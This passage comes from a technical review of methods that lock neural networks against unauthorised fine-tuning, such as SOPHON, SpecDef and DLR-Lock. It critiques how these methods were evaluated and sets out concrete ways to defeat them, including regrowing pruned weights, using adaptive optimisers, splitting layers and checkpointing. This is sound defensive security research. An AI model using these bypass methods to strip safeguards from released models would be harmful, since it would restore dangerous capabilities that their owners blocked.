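The best attack got 96% from CUTI-domain, 79% from NTL and 32% from the pruned model. For CUTI-domain at the smallest learning rate, training every layer instead of only the final ones raised the result from 7% to 96%.

However, these attacks were very short. The paper gives a batch size of 256 images per weight update, so a pass over 729 images takes three updates, and 30 passes take about 90. An attacker could run thousands of updates in a few minutes, so the pruned model's 32% is a weak lower bound on what an attacker could get. The test also has no from-scratch result at 10%, so it doesn't show the attacker's gain.

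### Both arms need a well-tuned attack

The same problem affects SLC-AUC itself, especially at the left end of the curve. With 1% of USPS, or 73 images, 30 passes would give only 30 updates. Poor training of the from-scratch network raises the score and makes the lock look worse, while poor fine-tuning of the locked model lowers it and makes the lock look better. Using one learning rate for both doesn't fix this, because random and pre-trained weights often need different rates and different amounts of training. For example, the object detectors trained by He and colleagues needed several times as many steps from scratch as from pre-trained weights.

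Some differences between scores may therefore come from the training rather than the locks. The pruned ResNet-18s scored much lower than the pruned VGG-11s. But ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, which make training from random weights easier, and the usual VGG-11 has none. Better results from training from scratch would lower ResNet-18's score even if the lock worked equally well on both networks.

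The scores for MNIST to USPS are also hard to reconcile with the test at 10%. NTL has an SLC-AUC of 0.23 and CUTI-domain has 2.03, so CUTI-domain's model should be far more useful to an attacker. Yet at the default learning rate, fine-tuning reached 79% from NTL and 56% from CUTI-domain. Fine-tuning from CUTI-domain may have done far better than from NTL with other amounts of labelled data, or the runs may have used different settings.

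### What a negative score implies

A negative score means that the protected weights were, on average, a worse starting point than random ones for the training procedure used. Since the attacker can always train from scratch, a score of −1.5 protects the owner no better than a score of zero, but a very negative score leaves some margin in case somebody finds a better attack.

A negative score may not be due entirely to the lock. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that starting unlocked networks from trained weights helps when labels are limited but lowers accuracy on new images when labels are plentiful. Ding and colleagues also found that an unlocked ResNet-18 trained on STL-10's photographs gave no apparent advantage on MNIST-M digits, so a lock on that model would have had almost no benefit to remove.

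To separate the two effects, a tester needs a third curve, for the unlocked model. The area between the unlocked and locked curves is the loss L(n), averaged in the same way as the gain. The paper plots all three curves for CIFAR-10 to STL-10. In that test, fine-tuning the unlocked model beat training from scratch even with all 5,000 labels, and pruning lowered the result for both networks. But the paper doesn't report matching scores for the unlocked model on the twenty digit pairs.

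### What an average over label budgets can hide

Averaging over budgets solves the problem in the first example, where a test at 10% missed the gain at 60 labels. It can also create the opposite problem. Take the same from-scratch accuracies of 30%, 60%, 90% and 97%, and suppose that another locked model gives 45%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The gains are +15, −10, −20 and −7 points, and the score is

½(0.15 − 0.10) + ½(−0.10 − 0.20) + ½(−0.20 − 0.07) = −0.26.

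This lock gets a good score although it raises the accuracy of an attacker with 60 labels by half. The losses at larger budgets cancel the gain at the smallest one, but no attacker would accept those losses, because anyone with 6,000 labels would train from scratch. One remedy is to count negative gains as zero before taking the area, which changes this lock's score from −0.26 to about +0.08. Another is to report the largest gain at any budget, which is 15 points here and 40 points for the lock in the first example.

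Averaging with SLC-AUC also assumes that an attacker is as likely to have between 60 and 600 labels as between 6,000 and 60,000. An owner worried about rare medical images, where almost nobody has more than a few hundred labels, should leave the larger label counts out of the average.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, made a related argument against scoring by area along the data axis. They were comparing encoders, not locks, and the area they criticised was the total error as the number of labels grows from one to n. They found that the choice of n could change which encoder ranked first. On MNIST with 60 labels, features from an encoder trained on MNIST itself scored 94, against 123 for features from a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 (lower is better). With 31,936 labels, the CIFAR-10 features ranked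 first, with 2,165 against 4,898.

Their alternative is to set a target performance and count the labels needed to reach it. Reaching an error of 0.1 took 3,395 labels with the CIFAR-10 features and 31,936 with raw pixels. The other encoder hadn't reached that error by the end of the test, so its result was "more than 31,936" rather than a misleading number.

If we draw straight lines between the points for the first invented lock, an attacker who wants 80% accuracy needs 600 labels with the locked model and about 2,800 without it. With the second lock, the attacker needs about 19,000 labels and would do better training from scratch. But if 45% accuracy is enough, the attacker needs only 60 labels with the second locked model, compared with about 190 from scratch. The owner therefore has to decide how accurate a model must be before it is dangerous. That is hard, but the owner can at least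 debate it openly, whereas it is easy to choose the range of an average without thinking.

Measures based on label counts still depend on the learning algorithm. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measures and suggest combining several algorithms. Someone testing a lock should take the best result from these algorithms at each label budget, since an attacker would do the same.

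### Regrowing the deleted weights

Ding and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of heavily pruned models partly to their smaller capacity. That explanation holds only while the deleted weights remain zero, and an attacker who has the model has no reason to keep them that way.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not restore all the deleted weights. If every weight into and out of a neuron is zero, and the neuron outputs zero, training never changes those weights. The incoming weights have zero gradient because the outgoing weights are zero, and the outgoing weights have zero gradient because the neuron's output is zero. The attacker can find the deleted weights easily, because they are exactly zero, and fix this by giving them small random values before fine-tuning.

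A more general version already exists for networks without locks. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) studies a method from Ash and Adams called shrink and perturb, which replaces the weights θ with

λ·θ + γ·θ_new,

where θ_new is a fresh set of random weights and λ and γ lie between 0 and 1 (they are unrelated to the constants in the pruning loss). With λ = 1 and γ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with λ = 0 and γ = 1 it is training from scratch. Ash and Adams found that values in between could beat both when new data kept arriving.

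An attacker could try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out labelled images. Unless the attacker picks the wrong value, this does at least as well as training from scratch, and it does better if the surviving weights contain anything useful. They probably do, since the pruned network still classifies its source data almost as well as before. The paper tests neither this attack nor simple regrowth, so we can't tell from its negative scores whether an attacker with 50 labels would gain from a pruned model.

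### Later use of the score

The closest later work, the EncoderLock paper by Ding and colleagues, went back to simpler measures. It reports falls in accuracy and a new index, which divides target accuracy before locking by target accuracy after locking, then divides the result by the same ratio for the source. For the labelled version of the lock, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, the index is about 11. The index doesn't take into account the accuracy of a model trained from scratch, so a lock can score high on a task where the attacker never needed the encoder.

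Hong and colleagues' survey lists non-transferable pruning as one of only three methods whose inventors had tested them against fine-tuning on target data. Their benchmark leaves it out, and the benchmark's published results come from testing with a single amount of data, the kind of test that SLC-AUC was meant to replace.

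## SOPHON: training a model to resist fine-tuning on a restricted task

Most domain locks make a model bad at the prohibited task without checking during training whether fine-tuning would restore its performance. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds simulated fine-tuning to the lock's training. The defender repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how well the attack works, and changes the original weights so that the next attack works less well. EncoderLock does something similar, but its simulated attacker trains only a new head, while SOPHON's can change every weight.

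SOPHON is for owners who publish their model's weights. The attacker has data for the restricted task, may know that the model is protected, and can fine-tune it in any way. Deng and colleagues aim to make fine-tuning the locked model take about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. They call it a partial success for the attacker if fine-tuning the locked model works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the unlocked model.

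### Playing the attacker

Let θ be the model's weights, and let φ(θ) be the weights after someone fine-tunes them on the restricted task by method φ. With L_T and L_S again as the errors on the target (restricted) and source (permitted) tasks, the defender wants

min over θ of −E[L_T(φ(θ))] + μ · L_S(θ),

where E averages over the methods an attacker might use and μ sets the weight of the permitted task. The problem has two levels, because the attacker starts from θ and lowers L_T, while the defender chooses θ so that the attacker ends up with a high L_T anyway. No formula gives φ(θ), so the defender has to run the attack. Each round goes as follows:

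1. Pick a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01 and a batch size between 50 and 250 images, and either keep the last layer or restart it from random weights.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the restricted task for 50 steps. The optimiser, meaning the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, is a popular one called Adam.
3. After every step, test the copy on other restricted images, and add up the results.
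4. Change the original weights to make that total worse for the attacker.
5. Train the original weights for a step on the permitted task, to repair any damage.

The default is 800 rounds, with three graphics processors each simulating one attack per round.

In step 4, SOPHON applies the slope at the copy's weights to the original weights. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 0.30 to 0.50, and the copy would do worse on the restricted task if that weight were slightly lower. The defender then lowers the original 0.30. An exact version would work out how changing the original weights alters all 50 steps of the attack. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation saves computation but loses some accuracy. SOPHON reverses an earlier method, model-agnostic meta-learning, which simulates fine-tuning to find weights that learn new tasks quickly.

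### Why the defender can't just maximise the error

The usual classification error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right class. Its slope with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p, so ordinary training takes smaller steps as p approaches 1. A defender who pushes p towards zero makes the slope larger, from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. The error also has no maximum, so the training has no point at which to settle. When Deng and colleagues tried pushing p towards zero this way, the error jumped abruptly or turned into invalid numbers.

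SOPHON instead minimises −log(1 − p), which it calls inverse cross-entropy. The slope of this loss has size p, so it shrinks as p falls. SOPHON's other option for classifiers trains the model to give every class the same probability, and its slope also shrinks as the probabilities even out. This second loss needs no labels, but it damages every way of classifying the restricted images. Inverse cross-entropy damages only the task that the labels describe. With photographs of faces, for example, it could block classification by race and leave other classifications alone.

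Image generators need a different substitute. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that training adds to each picture, and maximising its prediction error is also unstable. SOPHON instead trains the model to predict zero noise for restricted pictures, so the model leaves them as noisy as before. The two classifier losses caused no instability in over 200 runs.

### Accuracy after 20 passes

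For the main tests, Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, a network with 54 million weights, on ImageNette and locked it against one dataset at a time. The attacker then fine-tuned all the weights for 20 passes over the data with momentum, an optimiser that updates each weight using a running average of its recent gradients.

| Restricted dataset | From scratch | Unlocked model, fine-tuned | Locked model, fine-tuned |
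|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL-10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Locking lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to between 96.2% and 97.8%. On MNIST, the unlocked model beat training from scratch by only 0.6 points, so pre-training gave almost no advantage for the lock to remove. The locked models' scores on MNIST and SVHN hardly changed from pass to pass. Always answering "1" would score 11.35% on MNIST and 19.59% on SVHN, so the locked models were probably giving every image the same answer.

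Other attacks on the CIFAR-10 lock gave similar results. Reinitializing the last layer and training all the weights reached 13.3% accuracy, and training only the new last layer reached 10.4%. The same attacks on a model locked by non-transferable learning reached 86.7% and 56.2%. Locks on four other networks kept the attacker's accuracy between 11.9% and 18.0%, though each lowered ImageNette accuracy by about 4 points. For ResNet-18, one of the four, training from scratch (72.1%) slightly beat fine-tuning the unlocked model (71.5%). Changing the batch size made no difference.

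At the four lowest learning rates, the locked model finished at 10% or less, but at 0.01 it averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. For five runs to have that mean and standard deviation, at least one must have passed 60%. An attacker would keep that run, which did about as well as training from scratch. Deng and colleagues consider 0.01 too high for fine-tuning, and the unlocked model was also erratic at that rate.

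At the lowest rates, the locked model's accuracy was about 1%, far below random guessing. As with the *Authority Backdoor* lock, an attacker could therefore try choosing the class with the lowest score.

Deng and colleagues trained the image generator on CIFAR-100 and locked it against photographs of faces. Before the attack, its error on faces was 0.990, roughly what a model gets by always predicting no noise. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, the error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The error fell from 0.750 to 0.705 over the last five passes, so the attack was still making progress when the test ended.

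### Fine-tuning for longer

Deng and colleagues also tried different optimisers, and continued the attack to 50 passes with three of them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 passes | Locked, 10 passes | Locked, 20 passes | Locked, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 10.2% | 10.6% | not given |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
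| Adam | 63.5% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

The lock probably failed against Adam because the attack ran for much longer than the defender had simulated. The defender simulated 50 steps, a fifth of one 250-step pass, while the full attack took 12,500. The lock held for at least 2,500 of those steps before it failed. An unfamiliar optimiser can't explain the failure, because the defender had simulated Adam.

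Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients still moves, but momentum doesn't do this. SOPHON may leave the model in a region where gradients are very small, which would explain both these results and why a high learning rate sometimes worked. If so, the lock mostly defeats attackers who take steps of the wrong size.

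Deng and colleagues report that a persistent attacker beats training from scratch by 10.1 to 13.4 points, at ten times the effort (40 to 50 passes over the data instead of 3 or 4). That ratio compares runs that ended at different accuracies, and the extra effort needed to reach the same accuracy depends on the optimiser. With Adadelta, the locked model took 20 passes to reach the accuracy that a model trained from scratch reached in about four. With Adam, the locked model was less accurate after 20 passes than a model trained from scratch was after one. But even 50 passes over 50,000 tiny images should take no more than a few hours on one graphics card, so the extra effort is a weak deterrent for a task of this size.

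The attacker's gain of 10 to 13 points disappears if the attacker picks a better network to train from scratch. In the same paper, a VGG network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 78.8% in 20 passes, the same as the best attack on the locked CAFormer. With longer training, a standard network reaches about 94% without pre-training, while the best result from the unlocked CAFormer was 90.1%. An attacker with this many labels therefore didn't need the pre-trained model, even unlocked.

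The lock's training covers only the attacks the defender simulated, and conference reviewers questioned how well the results would extend to others. Deng and colleagues list resetting the last few layers to random weights as a common way to begin fine-tuning, but they tested resetting only the last one. Resetting every layer is the same as training from scratch, so an attacker who tries several depths, including all the layers, and keeps the best result should do at least as well as training from scratch. The paper mentions only preliminary tests with LoRA, in which the lock held.

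### How many labels the attacker had

Deng and colleagues state that they split each restricted training set equally between defender and attacker, which would give the attacker 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. But each pass of their attack made 250 updates with 200 images each, which implies that the attacker had all 50,000 training images. The update counts for the other batch sizes imply the same number. Whichever figure is right, they never varied it, so their experiments can't show how the attacker's gain changes with the amount of labelled data.

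STL-10, with only 5,000 training images, comes closest to a test with few labels. However, the unlocked model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.7% over the last five passes, so 20 passes were too few to finish training even without a lock. The paper does not include a longer attack on this dataset.

An attacker with 500 labels could still make 12,500 updates by reusing the same images, though the model would probably overfit. The attacker could also train on other data first to get the model out of the bad region, and then use the 500 labels for the restricted task. The benchmark by Hong and colleagues suggests this could work. Even ordinary fine-tuning on source images raised a SOPHON model's target accuracy from 24.8% to as much as 38.1%, and TransNTL did much better.

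The same benchmark includes the only independent test of SOPHON with target labels among the studies discussed here. A tenth of the target training set was enough for 72.9% accuracy, or 68.5% when the attacker reinitialized the last layer. This attacker did much better than one with a full training set, probably because the benchmark's lock was weaker to begin with. It left the model well above guessing on the target and lowered source accuracy by almost 19 points. The benchmark limited the lock's training to 50 passes, and Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs an extremely large number. The benchmark's two datasets are also similar, which makes it hard to damage one task without the other. The 72.9% may therefore be a poor guide to a carefully trained SOPHON model, but an owner with limited computing power could easily end up with a lock like the benchmark's.

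### Model immunisation

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, had already applied the same two-level idea to text-to-image models and called it model immunisation. Their simulated attack is only one step long, but each round continues from where the last one stopped. They started with versions of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, from which another method had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes. After three passes of LoRA fine-tuning over 20 pictures, a classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5% of new images, compared with 2.2% when the model had been immunised.

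As a side effect, the classifier's accuracy on nine other kinds of object fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. Protection also varied against DreamBooth, which teaches a generator to draw one particular object. For a chair and a lighthouse, the immunised model reproduced the object more closely than the unprotected one. Zheng and Yeh also tried raising the error without simulating an attacker, but this ruined the model for other uses.

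Nobody can train an image generator from scratch on 20 pictures, so this attacker's alternative to the locked model is another public generator. In these experiments, that could be the original Stable Diffusion, which can generate images of parachutes without fine-tuning.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the side effects. It alternates training on safe images with a step that raises the error on harmful images and pushes the network's internal features for them towards random noise. Other images stayed close to their original quality, though protection was generally a little weaker than with IMMA. When the attacker fine-tuned on paintings in the style of Van Gogh, the model resisted for about 600 steps. It then began to produce near copies of the training pictures, which a 500-step test would have missed, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such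 as a cat.

For probing, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* uses the condition number, κ, to quantify how slow training can be. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance from the best head by at most 1 − 1/κ. Halving the squared distance therefore takes up to 7 steps when κ is 10 and up to about 700 when κ is 1,000. With a vision transformer, the paper's method raised κ about eightfold for recognising car models, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. The paper also finds that no linear encoder can make the harmful task as slow as possible to learn and the permitted task as fast as possible if the data for both tasks vary most along the same directions, in the same order. Owners would therefore have most trouble blocking tasks that resemble the permitted one.

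Several of the SOPHON researchers later worked on *Patronus*, which states how large an attack its lock can withstand. It simulates 20 steps of fine-tuning and trains the part of the generator that produces the final picture to return a blank for sexual content. When the attacker fine-tuned on 200 captioned sexual images, the lock held for all 500 steps of the test, while two earlier protections failed after about one and ten steps. With more than about 2,000 images and 500 steps, the lock begins to let some unsafe pictures through. These limits are more useful to an owner than the label "non-fine-tunable", because the owner can compare them with what likely attackers have, and anyone with a graphics card can easily run 500 steps.

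Newer defences for language models also depend on limits to the attack. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a protected model with 2 billion weights on economics, as an ordinary user might, and then attacked it for ten passes. The attack scored 5.1% on their measure of success, against 6.5% for an unprotected model, so the defence kept only a small advantage. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes an attacker with about 100 harmful examples and excludes anyone who deletes, replaces or separately retrains the protected weights, because this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who knows the design would still have good reason to try these methods. The private-mask scheme in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* hinders every kind of unauthorised fine-tuning, so the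 defender doesn't have to predict the harmful task.

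## DLR-Lock: making every fine-tuning run expensive

SOPHON protects a model against fine-tuning on tasks its owner chose in advance. Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple designed DLR-Lock to make a language model harder to fine-tune on any task. Anyone can still run the released model and change its weights, but each training step takes much more memory or time. This also affects people who want to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

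### The locking factor

Sakamoto and colleagues judge a lock by what an attack costs. Let C(f → p) be the GPU-hours that the cheapest method needs to bring the unlocked model f to performance p on some task, and let C(g → p) be the same for the locked model g. The lock has a locking factor κ, greater than 1, if

C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

for every task and every level of performance. (This κ has nothing to do with the condition number.) If the unlocked model takes 2 GPU-hours and κ is 10, the locked one takes at least 20. Failed runs count towards the cost, so an attacker who tries five learning rates pays for all five. A second condition limits how much the lock may worsen the released model on any task.

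The definition covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented, so an experiment can only give an upper bound on κ. If the best attack tested needs ten times the resources of ordinary fine-tuning, κ is at most about 10, and a more efficient attack would lower that bound.

The locking factor κ compares the computing needed to reach a given performance, whereas the attacker's gain G(n) and the loss L(n) compare accuracy for a given number of labels. If an attacker needs ten times the computing to reach the same accuracy with the same labels, κ is 10 but L(n) is zero. The locking factor also leaves out the outside option, because it compares the locked model only with its own unlocked version.

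### Why rescaling the weights isn't enough

Some changes to a network's weights leave its outputs exactly the same. Researchers call them weight symmetries, and they look like an easy way to build a lock. Take a neuron followed by one more weight:

w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x).

With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6. If the owner divides w₁ by 100 and multiplies w₂ by 100, they become 0.02 and 300, and the output is still 6. But adding 0.01 to w₁ now changes the output by 3 instead of 0.03, so training has to take very small steps with w₁. It also needs very large steps with w₂, which is now 100 times bigger and has a slope 100 times smaller.

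An attacker who looks at the weights will notice that one layer's weights are far larger than the other's. Setting both weights to √6, or about 2.45, restores the balance and gives the same output, and the attacker doesn't need to know that the owner used a factor of 100. The same approach works when the owner inserts a matrix and its inverse, since the attacker can multiply the layers together and split the product into two balanced factors.

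Rescaling is a weak lock even against an attacker who doesn't notice it. Sakamoto and colleagues applied a factor of 100 to a simple two-matrix problem. Plain gradient descent almost stalled, but Adam still converged, though more slowly.

Choi's *Secret Coordinates* examines what a secret symmetry can still protect. The owner rotates a layer's internal features by a secret amount and reverses the rotation in the next layer, so an attacker who tries to edit individual features edits the wrong ones. In a simple linear model with 1,024 features, such edits achieve on average about 0.2% of the intended change. However, full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters of sufficient rank get around the rotation.

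### Searching for weights that resist training

An owner could instead train the model with a reward for being hard to fine-tune and a penalty for any change in its outputs. The attacker then has no simple formula to reverse. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this is self-defeating, because the owner has to use gradients to find weights where gradients work badly, and the attacker has the same gradients.

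They tested a simplified version on a two-layer network for MNIST. They trained the network to keep its outputs while either moving its weights far from where they began or making the error surface sharper. They tried three learning rates and 29 settings for how strongly to push for either change, but no run achieved much of either without spoiling the outputs. Suitable weights exist, since rescaling produces them, but gradient descent couldn't reach them from the trained network.

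This evidence is limited because it comes from one tiny network and two indirect measures of difficulty. SOPHON's two-level training counts somewhat against the argument, since it found weights that withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, though the lock failed under longer attacks.

### Spectral locking and its limits

In their 2025 workshop paper, Rosati and colleagues proposed iteratively raising the singular values of the weight matrices until training on any task becomes too slow and unstable to work. They compared this to digital rights management, where laws against circumvention support technical locks. Sakamoto and colleagues classify this version as a self-defeating search. The 2026 version of SpecDef needs no search because the owner scales the singular values directly.

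Rosati and colleagues tested the newer version on an 8-billion-weight Llama model after another method had removed its dangerous biology knowledge. They locked it by multiplying the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by 10,000. Without the lock, fine-tuning brought the model's score on a biology test back above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With the lock, the model broke down after about ten steps at all five learning rates and scored around 20%.

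A weaker lock can speed up an attack. At the lowest learning rate, an unlocked Llama model trained to give harmful answers took about 293 steps to reach the target score. With a weaker lock that used a multiplier of 1,000, the runs took about 33 steps on average to reach the target or break down, and their mean final score was still above the target.

Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker could undo such locks by enlarging the model, which spreads each large singular value over several layers. If the attacker splits a layer into k layers, a singular value of M becomes M^(1/k) in each, so a million becomes 100 in each of three layers. In a test on one locked layer with a multiplier of a million, adding two layers let fine-tuning reach 60% in 100 steps.

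For a smaller model with 360 million weights and every layer locked, the attacker had to make the locked model about 4 times larger to undo a multiplier of 100,000 and about 10 times larger to undo one of 10 million. Making the multiplier 100 times larger therefore made the attacker's model only 2.5 times larger. Multiplying the inserted layers back in would take even less compute.

They distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the lock, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef could stop a user from accidentally removing a model's safeguards, but it gives little protection against a determined attacker. They conclude that security will need methods that don't work by slowing convergence.

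### Private Mask Pre-Training

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* calls its private-mask scheme Private Mask Pre-Training. After 500 warm-up steps, the owner selects the weights with the steepest slopes, by default 70% of them, and trains only those. The other 30% stay frozen but are still used in every calculation. In theory, the error is fairly flat along the trained weights and steep along the frozen ones, so somebody who updates all of them together damages the model while trying to improve it.

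The table shows accuracy for a model with 1.1 billion weights on three language tasks. Guessing would score about 50% on the first two and 33% on the third.

| Task | Ordinary: before → after fine-tuning | Masked: before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 50.7% → 83.1% | 50.8% → 76.0% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 50.6% → 79.4% | 50.7% → 63.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 36.8% → 71.2% | 32.8% → 59.5% |

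The masked model improved less on all three tasks. But both models scored close to chance before fine-tuning, so, as Sakamoto and colleagues point out, those scores can't show that the lock preserved the model's abilities. The batch sizes and step counts imply that each model saw only about 164 million tokens in pre-training, compared with 140 billion for the models that Sakamoto and colleagues trained. The masked model may have learned less in pre-training, which would also make it fine-tune worse.

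Two other results suggest the mask does something more. Fine-tuning with the mask matched or beat fine-tuning without it on every task, and a random mask of the same size gave a weaker lock. Comparing how well the two pre-trained models predict ordinary text would help settle the question.

The mask may be hard to hide. The paper's analysis assumes an attacker who doesn't know the mask's size or what gradients a masked model usually has, but Kerckhoffs's principle requires assuming a stronger one. The paper's plot of the gradients also leaves out those near zero, which belong mostly to frozen weights and could help reveal the mask. Because the frozen weights stop changing early, anyone who could reproduce the owner's starting weights and warm-up could find the mask by comparing the resulting weights with the released ones.

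### A long chain of thin layers

DLR-Lock makes each training step more expensive, instead of relying only on extra steps. Language models of the usual kind alternate attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every feed-forward block with a deep low-rank residual network (DLR-Net), a chain of thin layers that computes nearly the same function:

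hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ · Uᵢ σ(Vᵢ · norm(hᵢ)).

Here hᵢ is the list of d numbers that represents a token. The layer rescales this list to a standard size (norm), compresses it to r numbers (Vᵢ), applies a nonlinear function (σ) and expands the result back to d numbers (Uᵢ). It then multiplies these numbers by a learned constant (αᵢ) and adds them to the original list.

Most experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million weights. Its d is 1,024, and the lock sets r to 32. Each thin layer then has about 66,600 weights, so 141 of them fit within the 9.4 million weights of an original block. With 28 blocks, the locked model has 3,948 thin layers. The curved functions between these layers prevent an attacker from multiplying them together.

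The number of layers matters because training has to keep information that inference can throw away. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight w. Training needs to know how the error changes with w, which is

(slope of the error with respect to the layer's output) × h.

The model computes h first, but the slope is available only after the calculation has gone through all the later layers and back. Training must either store h until then or recompute it. Someone who is only running the model can overwrite h as soon as the next layer has used it.

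Each thin layer stores about 3 × 1,024 numbers per token during full fine-tuning. For 3,948 layers, that is about 12 million numbers per token, or 24 megabytes at two bytes each. A modest batch of 8,192 tokens would need about 200 gigabytes, but the H100 graphics processor used in these tests has 80. The memory for these blocks grows roughly in proportion to d/r, which is 32 here.

### What the lock costs the owner

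The owner makes the lock by distillation, in two phases. In the first, each chain learns separately to imitate its original block. Small errors add up across the 28 blocks, so the second phase trains all the chains together until the whole model's predictions match the original's.

Sakamoto and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 21.5 to 182 after the first phase and fell to 23.4 after the second. Running the second phase for three times as long brought it back to 21.5.

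The locked models did worse on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | 0.6B: original → locked | 8B: original → locked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 40.3% → 36.8% | 73.0% → 58.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 55.9% → 50.7% | 80.9% → 76.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 47.3% → 43.5% | 74.9% → 70.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 63.8% → 63.8% | 86.6% → 83.5% |

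The biggest loss, 15 points on MMLU, is serious because guessing scores 25% and the original 8-billion-weight model was only 48 points above that. Sakamoto and colleagues blame it on distilling models of every size on the same number of tokens and on not having Qwen3's training text. An owner locking its own model would have that text. When the researchers pre-trained their own models and locked them with the same text, accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points. However, those models were near guessing on MMLU from the start, so we can't tell from them whether using the original training text would have prevented the 15-point fall.

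Ordinary users also wait longer. With specially written code, the locked 8-billion-weight model took 1.2 times as long as the original to read a prompt of 32,768 tokens, but 5.9 times as long for a single prompt of 128. The relative slowdown is smaller on long prompts because attention takes up most of the time.

### How much more an attacker pays

In the main test, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text for 5,000 steps, at four learning rates. The locked model never reached the original's best loss, so they compared the two by working out how much sooner the original reached the locked model's best loss.

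| What is compared, at the same loss | Locked ÷ unlocked |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 4.8 |
| Arithmetic operations | 6.4 |
| Time, with compiled code | about 25 |
| Time, with uncompiled code | 109 |

The second row includes the work of recomputing activations (the intermediate values, such as h) that don't fit in memory. Recomputation raises the work from about 6 operations per weight and token to 8, which increases the 4.8 to 4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4. Sakamoto and colleagues treat this as a minimum that better software can't lower. But an attacker could avoid recomputation by processing one sequence of 2,048 tokens at a time and adding up the gradients. By the calculation above, the chains would then need about 50 gigabytes, which may just fit on the same processor. A better training recipe could also reduce the 4.8.

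The figure of 109 is too high because it comes from running the chains as thousands of tiny separate operations, which is very slow. Run this way, a training step took 24.1 times as long for the locked model as for the original. Compiling the code, which anyone can do with standard software, cut that to 5.26. Training also uses 4.8 times as many tokens, and multiplying the two gives the estimate of 25 in the table. An attacker who wrote special code for training could lower it further, but probably couldn't speed up training as much as the owner can speed up inference, because training still has to move all the stored activations in and out of memory.

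The extra tokens also depend on the task. The next table gives results for the models that Sakamoto and colleagues pre-trained themselves.

| Fine-tuning data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Following instructions | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answers | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

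For harmful answers, the case that worries safety researchers most, the largest locked model needed less than twice as many fine-tuning tokens as the original. The test measured how well the models predicted harmful text, and Sakamoto and colleagues do not establish whether the models' own answers became more harmful.

### Attacks that leave the chains in place

The obvious response to a memory shortage is checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the others as needed. Checkpointing cut the locked model's peak memory to 31.8 gigabytes, below the original's 37.6, leaving only the extra training time as an obstacle.

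An attacker who freezes the chains and trains only the rest of the model must still store or recompute the input to each thin layer. Freezing an ordinary linear layer removes this need, but each thin layer begins by rescaling all 1,024 numbers in its input, and the slope of that operation depends on those numbers. The attacker could instead stop gradients from passing through the chains, but earlier layers would then get misleading training signals.

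Sakamoto and colleagues tested low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the attention blocks with the chains frozen. The best loss was 2.64, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the original. Without checkpointing, even this attack ran out of memory. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time didn't close the gap either.

These attacks may not be the strongest available. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that tests of such defences can easily make them look more durable than they are, and the lock's inventors ran all the tests here. Their full fine-tuning attacks used a single learning rate for the whole model, never above 0.0001. But they trained the chains at 0.001, with the attention blocks frozen, when they made the lock. An attacker could likewise use a high rate for the chains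 and a lower one for everything else.

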